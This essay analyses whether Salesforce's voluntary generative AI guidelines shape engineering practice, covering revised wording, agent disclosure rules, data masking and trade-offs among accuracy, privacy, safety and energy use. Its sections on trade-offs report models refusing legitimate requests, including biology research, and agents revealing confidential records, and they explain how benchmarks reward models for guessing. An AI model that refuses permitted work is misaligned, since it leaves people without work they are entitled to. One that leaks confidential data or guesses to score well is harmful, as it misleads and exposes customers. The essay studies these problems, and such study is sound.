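# Whether voluntary principle sets for generative AI change engineering practice

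## What the principle sets say and what would count as an effect

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. Developers train a model on a very large body of examples, and the model generates new material that follows similar patterns. The output is often useful, but it can be false or offensive, and the training data may include work whose owners never agreed to its use. Many companies that build these systems have responded by publishing principle sets, which are short lists of values that the companies say guide how their staff build AI. No outside body enforces them. A voluntary commitment is narrower. It is a public promise, made without any legal duty and often to a government, to do a particular thing, such as testing a model before release.

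Principle sets are easy to publish, which raises the question of whether they change what engineers do. Salesforce, a US company that sells software for managing sales, marketing and customer service, is an unusually well-documented case. In *Generative AI*, published on 7 February 2023, Goldman and Baxter (2023) set out five guidelines for the company, on accuracy, safety, honesty, empowerment and sustainability. They called the guidelines "very much a work in progress" and built them on a more general list of AI principles that Salesforce had drawn up in 2018. Later in 2023 Salesforce described the five as "helping Salesforce AI engineers create ethical generative AI right from the start". That causal claim may be true, but the guidelines alone cannot establish it.

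### What the five guidelines ask for

To act on a principle, an engineer has to turn it into a rule, a test or a task, a step known as operationalisation. This is easier if the text supplies an action, a threshold for what is good enough, a person who answers for the result, and a record that others can check later. Goldman and Baxter supply actions, to varying degrees. They give no threshold, responsible person or record under any of the five headings, and they assign most of the duties to an unspecified "we".

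Accuracy is the longest entry. Salesforce commits to delivering results that "balance accuracy, precision, and recall" by letting customers train models on their own data. Precision is the share of the items a system selects that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that it finds. Both measures suit systems that sort and predict, but it is not obvious how to calculate either for a paragraph of generated prose. The rest of the entry is more practical. Staff should tell users when the truth of an answer is uncertain and let them check it. They can cite sources, explain why the model gave its answer, highlight parts worth checking (statistics, dates, recommendations), or stop some tasks from running without a person, so that generated code does not go live unreviewed. Engineers can build all of these, but the text does not specify how uncertain the system must be before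 it shows a warning, so a company could claim to comply whether its product warned on every answer or on one in a thousand.

Of the guidelines, safety comes closest to a list of engineering tasks. Goldman and Baxter tell staff to assess models for bias, explainability (whether people can find out why a model gave its answer) and robustness (whether it holds up under odd or hostile input). They also call for protecting personal information in training data and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to make it misbehave. Their one example of a guardrail is sending generated code to a sandbox, an isolated test area, before it can reach a live system. Anyone with access to the company can find out whether a red-teaming exercise took place. Salesforce (2025) could therefore tell the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that there had been 19 internal and 2 external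 exercises by September 2024. The guideline sets no required number of exercises and no score at which a model fails, so it gives no basis for judging whether 21 is many or few. The promise to "make every effort" does not help much as a standard, because nobody meets it literally.

Honesty is the heading most likely to mislead an outsider. It asks staff to respect where training data came from and make sure they have consent to use it, for example when the data is open-source or user-provided. It also asks them to be open that an AI created a piece of content "when it is autonomously delivered", as with a chatbot's reply to a consumer, and watermarks are one way to do this. Read plainly, the guideline requires no disclosure if a model drafts an email and a salesperson sends it. Salesforce's later post from 2023 lists the same five guidelines but calls this one "transparency", which is arguably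 the better name.

Developers of large language models often use "honesty" to mean that a model does not deceive the person it is talking to. Suppose a company had consent for its training data, and its customer-service agent states that it is an AI but then invents a refund policy. The company has still met Salesforce's honesty guideline. The invented policy is an accuracy problem, because Goldman and Baxter put the duty to admit uncertainty under accuracy. For a developer who uses the word in the other sense, whether the agent was dishonest depends on whether it deceived the customer or was merely mistaken. Salesforce's sense leads engineers to check data licences and interface labels, while the model developer's sense leads them to test what the model asserts.

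The empowerment principle states that some processes are best fully automated and others need human judgement, and it directs staff to "identify the appropriate balance". Its only concrete example, generating the text that describes an image, is about access for all users. A team could report that it had found the balance whether it automated everything or nothing.

The sustainability principle is vaguer still. Staff should develop "right-sized models where possible" to reduce the company's carbon footprint. The stated reason is that a smaller, better-trained model sometimes outperforms a larger one. The principle sets no limit on model size, energy use or emissions. A team would choose the smaller model anyway if it performed better, and "where possible" leaves the decision to the team when the larger model is slightly better.

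Salesforce may well have internal owners and thresholds for these duties that its guidelines, a four-minute article, leave out. According to its *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025), the company's internal ethics reviews assign each problem to an owner with a deadline. Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report* adds that product teams "are expected to" complete a responsible AI attestation before deployment, which would give an auditor a record to check. Salesforce also told the OECD that its reviews rely partly on "defined thresholds", but didn't give the values there. An outsider still can't tell from the guidelines alone whether a given product passes.

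### From "We need to deliver" to "We deliver"

Salesforce has since rewritten the guidelines. An Australian copy, last modified in April 2024, still has the original wording. The main newsroom copy of Salesforce's *Generative AI* (2023), last edited on 27 March 2025, has different wording under every heading.

| Heading | Early wording | Wording by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "We need to deliver verifiable results" | "We deliver verifiable results" |
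| Safety | "we should make every effort" | "we make every effort" |
| Honesty | "We must also be transparent" | "while also being transparent" |
| Empowerment | "We need to identify the appropriate balance" | "It's important to identify the appropriate balance" |
| Sustainability | "we should develop right-sized models" | "it's paramount to develop right-sized models" |

The page still bears the date of 7 February 2023. It has an editor's note about renamed products and none about the guidelines.

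Salesforce also softened a second text. In October 2024 it issued principles for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, under the same five headings and with "must" in several of them (Salesforce, 2024). In a later copy, it replaced "We must also be transparent" with "it is important to be transparent". The impact report of February 2025 already has the softer wording, which suggests that the company revised its language on these matters around the start of 2025.

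Salesforce changed "We need to deliver verifiable results" to "We deliver verifiable results." The original sentence states a duty, and it stays true even if the company fails at that duty every day. The new one is a factual claim that bad enough products would make false, so in that respect it leaves Salesforce more exposed. But an employee who wants to slow down a hasty launch can no longer quote "must" and "should" in a meeting, because Salesforce removed those words. Under empowerment and sustainability, it replaced them only with a statement that something matters, which is not even a factual claim about what the company does.

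The edit provides almost no evidence about engineering practice. Practice may have caught up with aspiration, making the present tense accurate, but the text would be the same if the communications staff had wanted a uniform style or the lawyers had wanted fewer self-imposed duties. The match between the two documents makes an accident unlikely, but it is hard to infer more from the wording.

### How the guidelines compare with other documents

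The five guidelines look loose compared with texts that companies write for other purposes. In its report to the OECD, Salesforce listed voluntary pledges it had signed, including the EU AI Pact and Canada's code of conduct for advanced generative AI. Salesforce says such pledges cover internal and external testing before release, sharing information about risks, and research on risks to society. By contrast, its AI Acceptable Use Policy, last updated on 5 August 2025 (Salesforce, 2025), is part of its contract with the businesses that use its AI.

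| Text | A typical clause | Who has to act | Stated consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 2023 (Goldman and Baxter) | Be transparent that an AI created the content | "We" | None |
| Voluntary pledges, as Salesforce summarises them | Test before release, inside and outside the company | Signing companies | None in the summary |
| AI Acceptable Use Policy of 2025 (Salesforce) | Tell end users when they are dealing with an automated system | Customers | Material breach of contract |

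It is easier to connect conduct with a promised act than with a value. Salesforce brought in outside experts to attack a coding product and a research model, and its February 2025 impact report ties that decision to the company's voluntary commitments to the White House. It would be hard to tie a decision to empowerment in the same way. But the list of pledges that Salesforce gave the OECD two months later omitted the White House commitments, and it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by them.

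Differences in vocabulary also make companies harder to compare. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 web articles that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 16 of them, or 3.8 per cent. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only seven used "ethics" in the body. Wilfley and her co-authors connect this pattern with ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation without placing any real limit on the company.

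The counts alone do not show what a company does, because how often it uses the word may not reflect how much work it does on fairness. They do show that matching headings across companies is unreliable. According to the same study, OpenAI's executives have presented safety largely in terms of catastrophic risk. In the Salesforce guidelines, safety means bias, toxic output, privacy and code that goes live too soon, so two companies could both report progress on "safety" without having done any of the same work.

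### Five levels at which an effect could appear

People who disagree about whether principles "work" often have different things in mind. An effect could appear at any of five levels.

1. **Wording.** The company publishes a principle, or rewrites one.
2. **Internal rule.** The company writes a rule that binds its staff or the customers who use its products.
3. **Development decision.** A team builds, changes, delays or drops something that it would otherwise have handled differently.
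4. **Released system.** The product that reaches users behaves differently.
5. **Outcome in the world.** People are better informed, suffer less harm, or are otherwise in a different position.

Evidence gets harder to find further down the list. The first two levels consist of text that companies can freely publish. The third usually happens in private, and the fifth may require a study of people who have never heard of the company. Decoupling is the usual term for a gap between the formal policy an organisation displays and the work it does, and here that gap would fall somewhere between the second and fourth levels.

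Salesforce's rule on disclosing AI agents is a useful example to trace through the list, because the company has left evidence of it at several levels.

Salesforce's honesty guideline first said "We must also be transparent". By 2026 the company had a longer version on a new website. Salesforce's *Trust in the Era of Agents* says the site launched alongside the company's second annual report on trusted AI. Under the longer version, people "should know when they are interacting with AI systems", and designers should avoid "unnecessary or excessive signals that could reduce clarity". This version is broader because it covers interactions as well as content, but designers can also cite it as a respectable reason to leave off a label.

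Salesforce set rules in its AI Acceptable Use Policy, launched in 2023. The August 2025 text requires customers to tell end users when they are interacting directly with an automated system "unless there is a human in the loop". It also forbids customers to pass off machine-made content as human work. The policy operationalises transparency fairly fully, because it specifies an action, who must perform it and a penalty. However, it puts the obligation on the customer, whereas Goldman and Baxter wrote that "we" must be transparent.

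The policy does not define a human in the loop, so the exception can be read in two ways. Salesforce sells an agent that emails potential buyers, and by default the system holds the emails in batches for a while so that a sales manager can review them before they go out. If a manager who could have read an email counts as a human in the loop, the customer has no duty under this clause to disclose anything, but if the manager must actually have read it, the duty still applies to unread emails. Much ordinary use is probably exempt under the first reading but not the second.

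The exceptions have also differed between versions. A June 2024 policy for Salesforce on Alibaba Cloud also let customers skip disclosure where the automation was "obvious from context". The August 2025 policy doesn't include that exception. The Alibaba text is a regional version and may always have differed from Salesforce's own, so the change doesn't establish that the company tightened its rule.

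The best public evidence of the development decision is Salesforce's statement in October 2024 that it had put "standard disclosure patterns" into agents that send messages to outsiders. The ethics review of the email agent also lists the label among its safeguards. Salesforce evidently decided to build disclosure into the product rather than rely on each customer to remember it. A description of the finished design does not show whether the team had planned the label from the start or whether anybody argued against it. A researcher would need early drafts, meeting minutes, or interviews with people who took part to find that out.

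Whether users are told they are dealing with an AI also depends on how customers run the system. Salesforce told the OECD that "users are informed whenever they interact with an AI system". The 2026 website says more cautiously that disclosure patterns exist "so customers can inform users". The two statements agree only if customers leave the label in place, but the 2025 impact report describes prompts and notifications as customisable. The direct way to check is to message a sample of AI agents that businesses have deployed and read the replies.

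Even if every message carried a label, the effect at the last level would still be unknown. Recipients may not read the label, and those who do may check a price more carefully, ask for a person, or carry on as before. Salesforce cites its own research that people trust AI more when a human leads the partnership, which is a reason for human oversight but has little bearing on whether a label helps the person who receives the email.

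### What would have happened anyway

Even if the inspection found that every agent announced itself, the label would be an effect of the honesty guideline only if it would have been missing without the guideline. The counterfactual is what the company would have done if the principles had not existed. If Y₁ is the share of agents that carry a label in a world with the principles, and Y₀ is the share in an otherwise identical world without them, the effect is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe Y₀ for Salesforce, because Salesforce did publish the principles. Researchers have to estimate Y₀ indirectly, and most disputes about the evidence are about that estimate.

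The disclosure rule has other plausible causes. When Salesforce announced its first AI Acceptable Use Policy, it said the policy was meant to align with "industry standards and our partners" and to protect customers. The 2025 impact report adds applicable regulations and identifies the partners as the outside companies whose language models Salesforce uses. Suppose Salesforce published an honesty guideline in February, one of those companies began requiring disclosure by contract in May, and the disclosure rule appeared in August. A before-and-after comparison would make the guideline look like the cause, even though the rule would have appeared in August without it.

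Comparing companies with one another introduces a different error, which is to credit a pledge with a difference between signers and non-signers that existed before anyone signed. Such a difference is called a selection effect. If ten of twenty companies sign a pledge to label their AI agents, and a year later eight signers and three non-signers label theirs, the gap is 50 percentage points. But if seven of the signers and the same three non-signers already labelled their agents before the pledge existed, 40 of those 50 points were there from the start.

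Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves ten points, which is one company. Even that estimate assumes that the signers would not have changed without signing, just as the non-signers did not change. The one company that changed may have signed because it had already scheduled the label for the spring.

Salesforce looks like the sort of company that would volunteer to adopt AI principles. By its own account, it weighed the risks of facial recognition in 2017 and chose not to build the technology, a year before it had any AI principles and about six years before its generative AI set. Comparing Salesforce today with a firm that never published principles would therefore mix the effect of this earlier caution with any effect of the guidelines.

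A set of principles may make no difference while managers would behave well anyway, but start to matter when money is short or the leadership changes, because staff can then cite a published text when they object to a bad decision. If so, studies from years without these pressures would understate the effect of the principles, and the removal of "must" would matter more than it seems to now.

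## Where accuracy, safety, honesty and sustainability conflict

A published principle helps an engineer in an argument only if it favours one side. When two principles in the same set conflict, colleagues on both sides can quote the company's own text, and whatever the company decides will be consistent with one principle or the other. An outsider who sees only the decision therefore learns little about whether the principles influenced it.

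Several pairs of principles in Salesforce's guidelines conflict. Researchers have measured many of these conflicts, and some are smaller than they look because a better design serves both principles. Others remain however good the engineering gets, and someone has to choose between the two principles.

### Accuracy against privacy

Salesforce treats privacy as part of safety. One of its main privacy tools is data masking, which replaces personal details in a prompt with placeholders before the prompt goes to a language model, often one run by another company. The software that does this, the Einstein Trust Layer, sits between Salesforce's products and the model. It looks for patterns, such as the number of digits in a US social security number, and for database fields marked as sensitive. If a prompt mentions a customer called Jim, the model receives a numbered label for a person instead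 of his name, and the software puts "Jim" back in the answer.

In 2024 Salesforce switched data masking off for Agentforce, its product for building AI agents. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, a post from June 2025, says masking delays answers and hinders the parts of Agentforce that plan and carry out an agent's steps. Many customers had also reported that agents answered less accurately with masking on. In the post's example, an agent has to look up one account and list similar ones, which it can't do without seeing details of the first. Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ*, also from June 2025, attributes the decision to "performance and accuracy".

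Salesforce says other protections remain. Its agreements with the major model providers forbid them from keeping customer data or training on it. Customers can set rules for what an agent may do and limit the data it can reach, and the Trust Layer still screens prompts, checks for bias and supports audits. The company also planned to host outside models inside its own network, starting with Anthropic's Claude, so that customer data would not leave. Masking stayed on for features outside Agentforce, such as suggested replies for service staff. In May 2026, Salesforce's training page *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* still described masking as "currently disabled for agents".

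Most of these protections cover a different risk from masking. A no-retention agreement governs what a provider does with a phone number after receiving it, while masking prevents the provider from receiving it. In *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, Salesforce says that some regulations forbid exposing certain data to a model, and that customers may want masking even if the provider retains no data.

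Whether the decision went against the guidelines depends on how one reads them. The privacy clause in Salesforce's text covers personal information "present in the data used for training". Read literally, this doesn't cover prompts that nobody trains on, so Salesforce did not break the guidelines, but on a broader reading of safety it gave up some privacy for accuracy. This was a real development decision, and the company disclosed it but gave no figures for the delay, the loss of accuracy or the number of customers who complained.

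The disclosure is also easy to miss. Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era*, a post about governing agents, lists "configurable data masking" among the safeguards for prompts. In *Salesforce*, an article on the German technology site heise, Härtfelder reported that the Trust Layer removes personal data before outside models receive it. A customer who read only these two pieces would probably assume that masking protects its agents.

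Independent measurements make the complaint about accuracy plausible. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models questions from eleven benchmarks, or standard tests. Each model saw the questions once in the original and once with names, places and similar details replaced by numbered placeholders. These are some of the scores for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

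| Test | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from retrieved documents (RGB) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Academic and professional questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Of these tasks, answering from documents is the closest to an agent's work, and all five models lost a lot of accuracy on it. But protecting customers' data probably requires a smaller loss than the experiment found, because the masking tool hid far more than personal data. In a question about solar eclipses, it replaced "Earth" and "Sun", and the model then picked the wrong answer. A company that masked only names and card numbers should lose less accuracy.

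A smaller test in *LLM-Redactor* (2026) is consistent with this. A judge model preferred the answer to the unmasked prompt in 78 per cent of 50 cases involving personal information. The answering model was very small, and a preference doesn't show how much worse the masked answers were.

Better engineering would partly remove this drawback. Salesforce's training material describes a detection error in which the software mistakes a ten-digit order number for a phone number and hides it. Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API* says that masking limits a prompt to 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words), even for models that accept more. The type of placeholder also affects performance. On the multi-step reasoning test, Deußer and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini scored 0.52 when one generic marker replaced every detail, and 0.70 when each person or place kept its own label throughout.

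Ashley Snyder of ServiceNow, a Salesforce competitor, wrote in August 2025 that her company's masking covers AI agents and can replace a real email address with an invented one, so the model still receives a coherent sentence. She gives no accuracy figures, but if the product works roughly as described, Salesforce had options between full masking and none.

Hiding a detail inevitably reduces accuracy when the answer depends on it. An agent looking for accounts similar to a hospital in Leeds needs to know that the account is a hospital and roughly where it is, so a placeholder that hides those facts would not work. Hosting the model inside Salesforce's own network removes the need to hide the data, because no outside provider receives it, but customers then depend more on Salesforce's security.

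### Accuracy against confidentiality

A private network does not stop an AI agent from revealing one customer's information to another. Salesforce researchers tested this risk in *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). They filled a Salesforce system with invented company records and gave AI agents tools to search it. Some questions were ordinary work, such as answering a customer from the company's help articles. Others asked for information an agent should refuse to reveal, including another customer's contact details, internal sales figures and unpublished pricing rules. A separate model judged whether the agent had refused.

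With standard instructions, the agents refused almost no requests for confidential information. The researchers then repeated the test with an added instruction to decline such requests. The table gives results for four of the nine models, in conversations with a single question and answer.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after | Confidential requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
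| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.8% → 33.1% | 0.4% → 24.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% → 9.5% | 0.0% → 34.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% → 8.5% | 0.0% → 62.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.6% → 22.5% | 0.0% → 1.7% |

The full results are more mixed than the clear trade-off Huang and colleagues describe. Task completion fell for six of the nine models and rose for two, and the average loss was under one percentage point. In longer conversations it fell for seven of the nine, by 2.5 points on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped from 26.1 to 15.1 per cent in these conversations, while Llama 4 Maverick rose from 22.0 to 28.1. Each figure is based on about 200 questions, so a change of a point or two could easily be chance. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may follow such an instruction better.

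Instructing the strongest agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to refuse confidential requests lowered its task success by 5.7 points, and it still failed to refuse about three-quarters of them. It is better for engineers to stop the agent from retrieving records that the person asking has no right to see. The agent then cannot reveal those records, and if the company sets the access rules correctly, ordinary customers are unaffected.

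Access rules can't protect a secret that the agent needs for its job. For example, the agent may have to apply a confidential pricing rule to calculate a quote, and the company then has to rely on the model not to reveal the rule.

### Accuracy against admitting uncertainty

Salesforce asks for both verifiable results and openness when an answer may be untrue under its accuracy principle. These two aims can conflict, largely because of how developers grade models. If a principle set defines honesty as not deceiving people, the same conflict would be between accuracy and honesty.

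*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how benchmarks reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so the model should guess whenever p is above zero. This holds even for a stranger's birthday, where p is about 1 in 365. A model that always guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains.

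Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t).

Multiplying this by (1−t), which is positive, leaves p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points for 75 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.)

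A model that is 95 per cent reliable on 60 of 100 questions and 25 per cent reliable on the other 40 would, on average, get 57 right in the first group and 10 in the second.

| | Answers all 100 | Abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67 | 57 |
| Wrong | 33 | 3 |
| Unanswered | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 67 | 57 |
| Score with t = 0.5 | 34 | 54 |
| Score with t = 0.75 | −32 | 48 |
| Score with t = 0.9 | −230 | 30 |

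The model gives up 10 right answers by abstaining and avoids 30 wrong ones. Abstaining is better whenever a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. That is almost certainly the case for a customer-service agent that might invent a refund policy.

In the example, abstaining raises precision (the share of answers given that are right) from 67 to 95 per cent but lowers recall (the share of all questions answered correctly) from 67 to 57 per cent. Salesforce asks its engineers to "balance" the two but does not say how many right answers they may give up to prevent a wrong one.

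A company can abstain this neatly only if its model can identify the 40 doubtful questions, which models can do fairly well. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model; chance would give 50 per cent. A model that relies on this measure will still withhold some right answers and assert some wrong ones.

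Models also have their own confidence threshold for answering, even if nobody chose it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B stopped answering when its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. Under the formula above, that threshold would suit a user for whom a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. When researchers told the model to use a particular threshold, it followed the instruction only partly, because it gave too little weight to its own confidence.

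Better training and document search can reduce the number of doubtful questions, though probably not to zero. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. And a model rewarded for guessing will still guess when a search finds nothing.

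Someone has to choose t, the confidence level above which a model should answer, because the right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given use. A guideline about uncertainty could change practice if it changed the score a company uses to pick its models. If the release team still compares models by the share of questions they answer correctly, it will choose the one that guesses, even if the guideline discourages guessing.

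### Safety against usefulness

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a separate filter. Harmful and harmless requests often use the same words, so stricter training or filtering usually blocks more of both. Salesforce does not list usefulness as a principle, but refusing a customer's reasonable question works against two that it does list, accuracy and empowerment.

Safety measures block few everyday requests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three models that anyone can download, which Beam's developers tested on 100,000 prompts from a large collection of chatbot conversations. Beam refused 2.3 per cent, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3 per cent. The collection leaves out prompts flagged as toxic, but some harmful ones probably remain, so some of these refusals were probably correct. The report acknowledges that Beam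 refuses harmless requests more readily when they touch on a safety topic.

People who work on such topics fare much worse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested a range of models on biology research questions, including some deliberately written as legitimate research requests. The models refused 20.0 per cent of these, and three models refused more than half. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent of the legitimate requests but only 51.9 per cent of the borderline ones. Refusing legitimate requests more often than borderline ones does not improve safety, so OpenAI could correct those extra refusals without reducing safety.

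Developers have already eliminated many refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how recent models respond to several sets of such prompts. The models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of the prompts in XSTest, an older set, and between 15.2 and 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Some of the improvement on XSTest may come from training on similar examples.

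In the same work, a separate filter accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals from Anthropic's Opus 5 on one hard set of harmless prompts. The filter blocked 17.4 per cent of requests before the model could finish an answer, and the model itself wrote a refusal to another 6.2 per cent. Retraining the model to be less cautious would therefore leave most of the problem in place. The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Searching for typical opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a rate of 32.8 per cent across all the prompts, against 20.9 per cent when a judge read the answers. For Opus 5 the same method gave too low a figure, 7.0 against 11.5 per cent.

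A researcher and a person planning harm will unavoidably sometimes type the same question, and the model cannot tell them apart from the text alone. Checking who is asking would help, but the company would have to collect more personal data, which would bring back the conflict with privacy.

### Accuracy against sustainability

Salesforce's sustainability guideline is about model size. Since the company wrote it, reasoning has become at least as important to energy use, because reasoning models generate a lot of intermediate text before they answer and each word takes energy.

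*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites measurements of about 0.42 watt-hours for a short query to GPT-4o and more than 33 for a long prompt to a reasoning model such as o3 or DeepSeek-R1. This roughly 80-fold difference exaggerates the effect of reasoning because it compares a short prompt with a long one. The review also reports that larger models and reasoning models tended to be more accurate and to cause higher emissions.

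*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) measured the electricity that graphics processors used while 86 downloadable models ran seven benchmarks. Many of the models can run with reasoning on or off, which gave 44 comparisons of the same model on the same hardware. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points out of 100, though the score fell in eight of the 44 comparisons.

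Those losses are partly an artefact of the test. The researchers limited the length of each answer, and reasoning models reached the limit on 17 per cent of requests, compared with 3 per cent for other models. When the researchers raised the limit for four models, scores on a mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, and energy use rose by up to six times. In the final doubling of the limit, one model used 1 watt-hour for each additional point and another used 239.

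For most of the set-ups that Yang and Armour tested, though, accuracy and energy did not conflict. For 61 of the 82 set-ups in their main comparison, an alternative scored at least as well and used less energy. The extreme case was Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on, which scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, averaged across the benchmarks. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a slightly smaller model that activates only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.5 with reasoning off and used 49 watt-hours. Storing a model's parameters in FP8, a more compact number format, cut energy use by about a quarter with almost no change in score.

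A company with one of those 61 set-ups can save energy without losing accuracy, but a company that already has one of the 21 efficient ones must give up some accuracy to save more. In each of the three hardware groups, a reasoning model scored highest, and a model with reasoning off came within five points of it using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. Five points may be worth the extra energy when the model checks contracts, but probably not when it drafts email subject lines.

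The same measurements suggest that Salesforce's guideline targets the wrong quantity. A model's energy use correlated more strongly with the length of its output (0.70 to 0.79) than with the number of parameters it activated (0.28 to 0.52). A team that followed the guideline and picked the smaller model could therefore use more electricity if that model wrote longer answers. Teams could avoid this mistake by measuring energy directly.

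Trying to save money will not always lead a company to the choice a sustainability principle would. At a fixed workload, Yang and Armour put the cost of processors at roughly $24,000 to $34,000 and their electricity at $500 to $1,700 a year. The electricity bill alone is therefore a weak reason to choose an efficient model, so a principle could make some difference. But a set-up that uses less energy often needs less processor time too, and a company would want that saving with or without a guideline. The figures cover only busy servers and downloadable models, so they may not apply to the closed models that Salesforce buys from other companies.

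### What the guidelines say about priority

Salesforce's guidelines don't rank their five headings and contain no rule for resolving conflicts between them. The word "balance" appears under accuracy and under empowerment, each time for a choice within that heading. Salesforce comes closest to a ranking in the sustainability entry, which begins "As we strive to create more accurate models" and then calls for right-sized models "where possible". This wording makes accuracy the goal and saving energy a secondary aim.

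Salesforce ranks its corporate values and puts trust first. This does little to resolve conflicts between privacy and accuracy, because customers have reason to trust both a company that hides their phone numbers and one whose agents give correct answers. In its training material, Salesforce presents the Trust Layer as a way to get the benefits of AI "without compromising" data security. In its post about masking, Salesforce more candidly calls the technique a "double-edged sword".

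A defender of the guidelines could reply that Salesforce deliberately left the balance to judgement. There is a good case for doing so, because any fixed order of priorities would give bad results somewhere. If privacy always came first, engineers would have to mask every prompt, including those for document search, where masking cut GPT-4o mini's score by more than half. Always putting accuracy first could justify sending almost any personal detail to an outside model. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does in each application, which no general benchmark can account for. Salesforce likewise tells customers that their own use cases and testing are the key to "striking the right balance" between security and quality.

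This is a reasonable defence of the missing ranking, but it doesn't settle who should make the judgement. Customers can configure masking themselves for features outside Agentforce, while Salesforce's training pages describe it as disabled for agents and mention no setting to change that. The company has therefore made the same choice for every customer, whether a hospital or a shoe shop.

A company that leaves a balance to judgement can still write down the result. Kalai and colleagues argue that a benchmark should state its confidence threshold even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, because a model's answers can then be adjusted to it and an auditor can check whether they meet it. Salesforce could do the same for each agent, without ranking its principles, by publishing how confident the agent must be before it answers, which personal data goes to an outside model, and how much accuracy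 the company gained by sending it. A customer could then object to a particular number, and an auditor could tell whether anyone had considered the balance.

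## Why a voluntary code might work, and how such codes fared in other industries

A company that published the confidence threshold of each of its AI agents would give its critics a number to use against it. Economists and sociologists have several explanations for why a company would bind itself in this way, or appear to. These explanations differ on which companies adopt a code and what they do afterwards, so evidence from older industries can help to choose between them. The US chemical industry is a useful case because its larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year since 1987, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme.

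### Five theories of voluntary codes

One theory is that a code can work as a costly signal. Customers can't see how careful a company is, so a careful company looks for a promise that a careless one would lose too much by making. A promise to publish the results of outside red teaming might work, because the results would do little harm to a company with a sound product and a lot of harm to one without. Both kinds of company can publish a list of values equally easily, so customers can't use it to tell them apart.

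The club theory starts from the idea that companies in an industry share a reputation. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the US public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except near the plants. Each company therefore had a stake in how the others behaved. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, observes that such codes have emerged only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks unsafe.

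Companies may also adopt a code to forestall regulation. If they improve their practices enough, or seem to, campaigners and legislators may turn to other issues.

The least flattering account is decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. They argued that organisations adopt formal policies because society expects them to, then keep those policies separate from daily work. A company can sincerely announce a principle and still give no one the time or authority to apply it.

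The last theory is that a voluntary code gives employees a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe may keep quiet, since a lone objector looks difficult, even if half the team privately agrees. With a published rule that nobody may put generated code live without review, everyone on the team knows that their colleagues will accept a missing review as a legitimate objection.

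| Theory | Which companies adopt the code | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signal | Those that already behave well | Little changes, unless companies improve in order to qualify |
| Club | Those with most to lose from the industry's bad name | Members improve if the club can catch and punish shirkers |
| Pre-emption | Those most exposed to new regulation | Conduct improves while the threat lasts, perhaps among non-members too |
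| Decoupling | Those that most need to look respectable | Conduct stays the same or worsens, especially where outsiders can't see it |
| Focal point | No clear prediction | Staff quote the code in disputes and win some of them |

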